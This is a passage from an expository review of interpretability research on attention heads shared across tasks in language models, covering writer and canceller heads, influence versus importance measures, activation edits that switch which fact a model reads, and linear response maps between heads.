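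The lexical task heads also influence the retrieval heads. When Yang and colleagues amplified the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads decoded to the right answer, and each one raised that answer's logit by more. In GPT-2, the inhibition heads influence the mover heads in much the same way.

A head can write the same words in two prompts but affect the answer differently, because the strength of its output varies. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea could be either the missile's maker or its country, and prompts containing this example activated the heads for makers less and the heads for countries more.

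### Helping one task and hindering another

A head that works against the correct answer in one of its tasks would be a more serious problem for the idea of a reusable part. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits, each labeled A or B according to a rule, such as A whenever the digits add up to more than 7. The model had to infer the rule and label a fifth pair.

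Wang selected heads whose effect depends on the example labels, then changed the rule in the examples and measured how each head moved the answer. Heads called writers push the answer towards the correct letter, while heads called cancellers push it away. Removing six cancellers from the 410-million-weight model raised its accuracy on one family of rules from 54.6 to 61.4 percent, while removing eight writers lowered it to 49.4 percent. Removing both groups left the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two letters almost unchanged, so an ablation that shows no effect can hide two large effects that offset each other.

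Wang then tested the same groups on other tasks. Removing the six cancellers raised the model's logit for the correct answer by 0.23 on capitals but lowered it by 1.56 on antonyms, so the group hinders the first task and helps the second. A single canceller, head 11.4, showed a smaller version of this pattern. It worked against the correct letter in both families of rules, slightly supported correct antonyms (removing it lowered their logit by 0.07) and had little effect on capitals.

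Head 11.4 could do all this with one operation, lowering the score of the words it attends to, as the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium does. This would hurt whenever the correct answer is a letter already in the prompt, and almost all of the head's harmful contribution on the rule tasks did come from the positions of the example labels. It would do less harm, and might even help, when the answer is a new word. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the head has so little effect on capitals, where the answer is also new.

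Another weakness, which Wang partly acknowledges, is that the comparison used different measures for the two kinds of task. The rule tasks were scored by the gap between the logits of the correct and wrong letters, and the vocabulary tasks by the logit of the correct word alone. That logit can fall without changing the model's prediction if every other word's logit falls equally. The model's baseline accuracy on the rule tasks was also only 54.6 percent, when chance is 50.

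### The same facts, a different question

In these comparisons, the text of the prompt changes along with the task, so a head might behave differently just because the words are different. Mohapatra and Bassett avoided most of this problem by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the question.

Each prompt describes a small network of three points with invented names and states which connections exist. In one example, Pibepaka connects to Kupepezi, and Kupepezi connects to Karaduki, but Pibepaka does not connect directly to Karaduki. The Compose path question asks whether both of the first two connections are present, and the answer is true. The Read direct edge question asks whether Pibepaka connects directly to Karaduki, and the answer is false. Three possible connections give eight such networks, and the two questions have opposite answers for four of them.

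For each model, the researchers chose three attention heads at increasing depth (H1 to H3) and one later point in the residual stream. They took two measurements at the last token of the prompt.

Influence measures how a head affects a later site. The researchers push the head's output up and down by a fixed amount, along the direction in which it differs between the two questions, and record what happens further on:

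influence of i on j = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 2δ

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the readings at the later site j after the upward and downward pushes on head i. Each reading is in units of one standard deviation of that site's ordinary variation, and the push size δ is 2 units. If the reading is 0.30 after the upward push and 0.22 after the downward one, the influence is 0.08/4 = 0.02.

Importance measures how much a site matters for the answer:

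importance of i = m − m(i replaced)

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the alternative, and "i replaced" means that the site's output takes its average value over reference prompts. If the margin falls from 8 to 5, the importance is 3.

### Influence in five models

The influences changed with the question in all five models. In Falcon-H1 1.5B, H1's influence on H2 went from −0.0145 under Compose path to 0.0010 under Read direct edge, while its influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The largest changes in the other four models involved H2. Under Read direct edge, H2 had more influence on H3 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and less influence on the later point in the residual stream in Qwen3 14B and Falcon-H1 7B.

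These effects are small in absolute terms. An influence of 0.0238 means shifting H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

Mohapatra and Bassett treated the six influences in each model as a six-dimensional vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two questions. They did the same with the four importance values. An angle of zero means that the pattern stayed the same, though all the values may have grown or shrunk by the same factor. The angle was larger for influence than for importance in all four models where they made the comparison. The table shows the size of the difference, with 95 percent intervals corrected for making four comparisons, and the angles for the three heads alone.

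| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.2° (25.5 to 34.8) | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3 14B | 12.0° (5.4 to 26.4) | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2° (3.5 to 48.2) | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 0.8° (0.1 to 3.5) | 8.5° | 12.7° |

The intervals are wide for Llama and Qwen, and the Falcon-H1 7B difference is tiny. The comparison also favours influence. The residual stream at a late layer carries nearly everything the model will use for its answer, so replacing it does far more damage than replacing any one head. This residual stream accounts for at least 97.8 percent of the squared length of the importance arrow, so the arrow's direction can change only slightly. In Gemma, the importance of the residual stream fell from 8.0 to 3.3 logits between the two questions, but the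 importance angle was only about 4 degrees.

The result disappears when the residual point is left out. Influence then rotated more than importance in Qwen and Llama and less in Gemma and Falcon-H1 7B, but none of the four differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The data support the claim that influence depends on the question, but not the general claim that heads change their influence more than their importance.

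### Switching the question inside the model

Two prompts with different questions still differ by a few words. To remove that difference, Mohapatra and Bassett left the text alone and changed the model's internal state. They numbered the three facts and asked either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They then calculated

Δ = average activation for the Fact 2 question − average activation for the Fact 1 question

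over reference prompts in which both facts are present or both are absent. Because the two questions have the same answer on these prompts, the difference should represent which fact to read and not whether the answer is true. The activations came from the residual stream just before layer 12, from the position of the fact number to the end of the prompt.

When the prompt asked about Fact 1, adding Δ made Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B answer as if it had asked about Fact 2, and subtracting Δ did the reverse. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, and both models still answered correctly on the 512 prompts where the answers agree. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer. In Gemma, the average margin for the answer to the question in the prompt went from +8.99 logits to −8.97.

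The researchers then checked what H2 and H3 respond to. For each fact, they measured the squared distance between a head's output on prompts where the fact is present and its output on prompts where it is absent. The table gives Fact 2's approximate share of the total over all three facts. The written question is always about Fact 1.

| Model | Head | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
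| Gemma 2 9B | H2 (26.9) | 7% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | H3 (32.7) | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | H2 (24.17) | 13% | 81% |
| Qwen3 14B | H3 (32.13) | 2% | 94% |

The same heads, with the same weights and text, now track a different fact. The influences among the four sites also moved towards the pattern that the Fact 2 question normally produces. The squared distance to that pattern fell by 93 percent in Gemma and 77 percent in Qwen.

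Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a shared head's role depends on the model's internal state, but their numbers also fit a head with one stable role. In Gemma, H2's response to Fact 1 was 81.6 before the edit, and its response to Fact 2 was 83.5 after it. Fact 2 replaced Fact 1 with almost the same response, as would happen if H2 always responded to the fact needed to answer the question.

The heads might not select the fact themselves. Once the model has computed its answer, any later head that reads the answer from the residual stream will respond to whichever fact determines it. The edit shifted responses in the same direction across Gemma's 672 heads and Qwen's 1,600. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the median score in the late layers was 0.93 for Gemma and 0.85 for Qwen. A change this widespread looks more like the whole later network computing the answer to a different question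 than like particular heads taking on new roles.

H2 and H3 also contribute little to the switch. Restoring either head to its unedited output, while leaving the edit in place, reversed at most 1.6 percent of the change in the answer margin.

### Predicting one head from another

The most direct test of changing roles concerns the link between H2 and H3. If the link is fixed, a given change in H2 should always produce the same change in H3. Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 up and down along two directions, one associated with each fact, and recorded the resulting differences in the full outputs of H2 (a₁ and a₂) and H3 (b₁ and b₂). They combined these into a response map:

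M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ / ‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ / ‖a₂‖²)

The map M predicts how H3 will change when H2 changes. If each change were a single number instead of a long list, M would be the ratio of the change in H3 to the change in H2. For example, if one push changed H2 by 2 and H3 by 1, and another changed H2 by 4 and H3 by 2, M would be 0.5. A new change of 3 in H2 should then change H3 by 1.5.

For each prompt, they built one map with the edit in place and one without it. They then changed H2 in a new way, giving it the output it has when one of the facts is different, and tried to predict H3's response using either the map for the model's current state or the average of the two maps. If the question did not affect the link, the two predictions would be about equally good.

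| Model | Error if H3 is assumed not to change | Error with the average map | Error with the map for the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0408 | 0.0161 | 0.0075 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.1240 | 0.1052 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current state instead of the average map reduced the error by 53.6 percent in Gemma and 5.0 percent in Qwen. Both reductions are statistically reliable, but the Gemma result establishes much more. In Gemma, the map for the current state removes 82 percent of the error of predicting no change, and the average map removes 61 percent, so a linear rule describes the link between the heads well, and the rule depends on the question.

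In Qwen, the same figures are 19 and 15 percent. Neither map predicts much of what H3 does, so the small gap between them is weak evidence about whether the link changes. Qwen's heads may be connected in a way that a linear map can't capture, or the two directions may miss most of the relevant change in H2. The formula could also contribute, because its factor of ½ makes the map predict only half of the response to either push if the two pushes move H2 in unrelated directions.

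Another experiment is easier to interpret because Mohapatra and Bassett made the same change to H2 in two situations. After further training on graph questions, both models had to say whether two connections were both present. In the first situation, the other connection was present, so the fact represented by the change would decide the answer. In the second, it was absent, so the answer was false either way. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in the first situation as in the second for Gemma, and 1.53 times as large for Qwen. After they subtracted the effect of random changes of the same size, Qwen showed this pattern for both connections they tested, but Gemma showed it for only one.

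All of this evidence comes from three heads per model, chosen for their combined effect on the answer in the graph tasks. The intervals cover variation between sets of invented names, but not the variation that would come from choosing other heads. Each response map also requires measurements on the prompt it will predict, so the maps don't yet show that a link measured on some prompts can predict behaviour on others.

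### Three meanings of "the same component"

The weakest claim that two tasks share a component is that they use the same location, such as head 16.25, which is what overlap counts measure. Two tasks can also share a job without sharing a location. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared two ways for a model to learn that an object is in a box, from a description of the box or from an operation that puts the object there. The two circuits used almost entirely different heads to attach objects to boxes, yet the researchers could patch the outputs of one group of heads into the other circuit with considerable success. The model seems to have two sets of heads for one job, much as the double-addition networks had two adders.

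Saying that a shared head does the same thing in two tasks can also mean that it computes the same input-output function. A head's weights are fixed, so this is trivially true unless it means that one short description of the function holds across tasks. "Writes the kind of answer required" may be such a description for head 16.25, and "copies the attended word" is a better-tested one for GPT-2's mover heads. Evidence for such a description has to come from correctly predicting what the head does on a task that wasn't used to form it. Swapping the head's outputs between tasks can't settle the question, because a general function should produce different outputs when given different inputs.

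In the strongest sense, a shared head does the same thing across tasks if it has the same effect on later layers, and ultimately on the answer. Gemma's response maps suggest that this effect can change with the question even when the facts and the heads stay the same. A head can therefore keep one function but help some tasks and hinder others, because later components use its output differently.

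Even if a head performs the same function in two tasks, researchers can't assume that ablating or amplifying it will have the same effect on both, so they have to measure it in each task.
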